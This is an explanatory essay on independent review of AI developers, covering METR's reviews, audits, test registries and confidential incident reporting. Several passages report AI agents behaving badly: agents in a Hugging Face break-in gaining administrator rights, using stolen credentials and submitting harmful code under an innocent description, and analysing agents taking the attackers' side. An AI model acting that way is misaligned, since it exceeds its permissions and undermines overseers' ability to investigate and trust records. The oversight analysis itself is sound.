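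METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, from which Anthropic had cut five passages. METR considered what kind of material each contained, whether Anthropic's stated reason fitted, whether the benefit of secrecy outweighed the loss to the public, and whether the passage bore on any of METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four passages as intellectual property. METR largely agreed, but found one of them only commercially sensitive. It thought publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself.

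Marked redactions are easier to assess than information left out of a report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not assess whether each answer belonged in the public report. Some of the answers were informative. An automated scan for dangerous incentives in Anthropic's training environments had failed on 4 per cent of the environments, although a basic human check found nothing worse in those. A test of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological flaws and probably overstated that ability. METR published both facts, and wrote that the second made it slightly more likely to expect undetected errors in other experiments.

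METR also noticed that Anthropic's report summarized an employee survey selectively. The report said that none of the 16 employees surveyed believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the system card, three had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Both documents were public, so anyone could have found the discrepancy, but few readers would have compared them.

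Overall, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence a reviewer cannot have before a release.

The process also improved the report. After Anthropic revised its draft, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. But a reviewer who works on drafts may not see the final wording. When METR (2026) reviewed one section of another Anthropic risk report, it expected the public version to contain the substance of the promised changes, though perhaps not the exact wording, and said it would publish a further review if any difference affected its opinion.

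### Six days at OpenAI

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had to work out from raw records what had happened in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board.

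An investigator who depends on a company for records needs a way to tell whether it has left any out. The researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts of agents that wrote 5 per cent of the messages, the chance of a sample of 100 containing none of those agents' messages would have been less than 1 per cent. The researchers concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

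This check depends on the copy of the board that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out.

The three researchers could not test the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The transcripts were far too long for them to read, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One did not spell out that an agent had acted maliciously when it used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under an innocent description. The researchers found no case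 of the analysing agents lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models and instructions involved, what the agents did and why, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI added whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour. California's deception claim depends heavily on OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring, so the report's omission of them doesn't help either side. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation would look for the causes in training and examine whether the planned remedies would address them, which could take weeks or months.

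### Who can edit or stop a review

METR also reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. Developers publish less about internal use than about almost anything else, so even this general finding added to what the public knew.

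The terms of three of METR's 2026 exercises differed considerably.

| Exercise | What METR saw | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | The unredacted report, a draft internal critique and private answers | Redact METR's review or veto its publication |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and private information from four companies | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave without any announcement, but not veto the industry report |
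| Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers | Redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work |

A veto protects a company less when the public knows that a review is under way. Anthropic let METR say so throughout the Opus 4.6 review, so readers would eventually have noticed if the review had never been published. But in the Frontier Risk Report pilot, a company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. This is Dye's problem applied to a missing review instead of a missing test result.

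METR put a short statement at the top of the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face report saying whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions that the text doesn't mention. A company can still delete a sensitive fact, but METR can then refuse to give it a clean statement, which tells readers that something important is missing without revealing what it is. How informative the statement is depends on METR's standard for "important". In the Frontier Risk Report, companies removed some interesting supporting details and still received clean statements, and METR acknowledges that it set a relatively high bar for objecting.

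METR explains in one report that its work depends on good relations with the companies. It left out of that report some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. During the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers worried that their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and this affected some of their wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Readers can therefore give considerable weight to what METR asserts, but should be slow to conclude that there was nothing to criticise where it makes no criticism.

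A company can also choose not to invite outside reviewers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but did not, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's report does include a review by one of the company's own models, which had access to internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A model can read far more than a visiting researcher can in six days, but this model's approval is not independent evidence because Anthropic trained it.

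### Templates that show what is missing

When developers choose the structure of their own reports, they can omit an awkward detail without leaving a visible gap. A standard template exposes the omission. In the earlier example, the developer gave results only for trials with the content filter on. If every report had a line for results with the filter off, the developer would have to report them, leave the line blank or lie.

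STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to explain, among other things, how a test relates to a real threat, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how people scored on the same test. A three-page template shows them how to set this out. However, developers don't have to use it, and those who do can still give answers as vague as any in a system card, such as "We used strong elicitation methods," which doesn't tell the reader what the methods were.

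For the Evaluation Cards project, Reuel and colleagues built a system that collects published test results and test descriptions, puts them into a common format and flags what is missing. The system does not rely on developers to fill in forms, which few have done. They based the format on a review of 52 papers and interviews with people who run or use evaluations. The median test had only 10.7 per cent of the documentation they looked for. For 98.2 per cent of model-test pairings, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers had no second figure to compare it with.

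The system can flag a published result that lacks its test settings, but it misses any test that a developer ran and didn't publish. Reuel and colleagues leave the recording of plans made before a test to other systems, such as registries.

### Registering tests in advance

A registry records a developer's plan to run a test before anyone knows the result. The developer in the earlier example ran five small trials and published only the one in which the model helped novices least. If it had registered all five, readers could have asked about the other four. In Dye's model, raising p, the probability that a developer has a result, from 0.75 to 0.99 reduces the share of developers that stay silent from 50 to 10 per cent.

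A 2007 American law requires the organisers of many clinical trials to register them and, in most cases, to post results within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that organisers had posted results on time for about 41 per cent of the trials that were due, and had posted them at all for about 64 per cent. Showing which results were missing was therefore not enough to get them posted when penalties were rare. But the registry gave the researchers a list of trials to check, and nobody has such a list for AI safety tests.

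A registry for AI tests would have to accept amendments, because testers often change their methods as they learn what a model can do, and it would have to show when the developer made each change. Registering tests of an unreleased model could also reveal its existence to rivals. A regulator could keep the entries secret until release, but then the public would not learn about models that a company only uses internally.

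The larger risk is that registration could lead developers to register and run fewer tests. Like a duty to publish results, it makes testing riskier for a developer that expects bad results. The template could reduce this problem by including a compulsory question for each major danger, such as "Did you test whether the model helps novices make biological weapons?" The developer could still answer no, but readers would see that it had not tested for that danger, and a false answer would be much easier to prove than a misleading omission.

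### Reporting in confidence

A developer may tell an official about a problem that it would never describe in a system card. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines how nine American industries handle such reports. The designer of a reporting system must decide, among other things, who reports and to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether near misses count, and who learns the reporter's name. Many of these choices depend on whether the main aim is to learn from accidents or to hold someone responsible. Few systems do both well, because people who fear punishment tend not to volunteer information.

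The best-known system for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1975 and has received more than two million reports. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's voluntary reporting system, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener, because developers compete more intensely than airlines do over the kind of information a report would contain. AI staff also have almost no unions, which help to run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes. Aviation's protection mainly covers individuals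 who admit mistakes, whereas most proposals for AI would protect companies.

Safe harbours address the fear of lawsuits. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports, though people don't always act as they say they will. In the earlier formula, t = 2(c − k), a developer facing c = 0.2 and k = 0.1 stays silent about scores below 0.2. A safe harbour that halved c would lower that threshold to 0. But if it also protected developers that reported a problem only after someone else had found it, k would fall too, and the benefit could disappear.

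The main objection is that confidentiality lets the developer withhold results from people who have good reason to know them. Suppose a developer tells an agency in March that its unfiltered model helped novices in 30 of 100 trials. A customer who buys that model in April doesn't learn of the result, and someone injured in June may be unable to use the report in court. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem in lawsuits over defective products, where manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to hide defects from the public.

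Kolt and colleagues suggest removing developers' names from some reports shared with other companies and experts, but keeping the names in the versions that reliable government bodies see. They admit that readers might recognise a developer from the tests it ran. That would make anonymity hard to maintain in an industry with only a few leading companies.

A narrower safe harbour would stop plaintiffs from quoting the report but still let them obtain the logs and question the engineers. Legislators could also limit it to near misses. In a hospital study cited by Wei and Heim, 82 per cent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. If AI incidents followed a similar pattern, a near-miss rule could protect most reports without disadvantaging people who were harmed. Aviation has a similar division, with the National Transportation Safety Board investigating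 serious accidents separately and publishing its findings.

### Audits and penalties

Penalties have little effect if nobody is likely to discover what a developer concealed. Audits raise that likelihood, and with it k. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much auditors must take on trust. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word, and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception. The researchers recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second, soon, for the leading developers. They say the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

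The Hugging Face investigation shows why the higher levels are difficult. OpenAI assured the researchers that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had. To rule out deception, they would have needed their own access to the systems that produced the records, and some assurance that neither OpenAI nor its agents had altered them first.

Audits also go out of date. A report on a company's safeguards can become misleading within days if the company changes its model or turns off a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and to withdraw the conclusions automatically when those conditions change.

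Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. But even a thorough audit adds little to k if the punishment is small. Under California's SB 53, raising the chance of discovering a violation from 5 to 80 per cent would raise the maximum expected fine from $50,000 to $800,000. Brundage and colleagues suggest stronger pressure, such as making audits a condition of government contracts. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually as long as they take part in good faith.

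Mandatory reporting can work even when the recipient does little with the reports. Wei and Heim cite research on state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. These laws reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent on average, perhaps because companies took more care. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the key. Complaints fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed the loophole.

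Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches to auditing. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. The defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but an injured person could have lost compensation because a certifier was careless. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report their misconduct.

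### Choosing and paying the auditor

Developers that can choose their auditors freely can shop for a favourable report. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each of three auditors has an independent 30 per cent chance of missing it. A developer that hires all three and publishes only the best report has a 66 per cent chance of getting at least one that misses the flaw, even if every auditor is honest. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their paper's contributors include staff from METR and Apollo Research, which already assess AI models and could gain work from compulsory audits, although the proposed rules would also apply to them.

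An auditor paid by the company it examines has a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted computing credits from OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth. The credits probably matter less than METR's need for access. Even a non-profit that refuses all payment can't review a company that stops inviting it. A legal right of entry would remove the need for an invitation. A government could also charge developers a levy and assign the auditors itself.

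In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators. An evaluator who works alongside a company's testers for months could notice an experiment left out of its reports, an omission that a reporting template or a visiting reviewer would not reveal. But embedded evaluators also depend on daily cooperation from the people they review, and would almost certainly sign a confidentiality agreement. That agreement would need to let them publish their conclusions without approval and say when the company had refused a request. Otherwise, if an evaluator raised no problems, the public couldn't tell whether the company had let them look for any.
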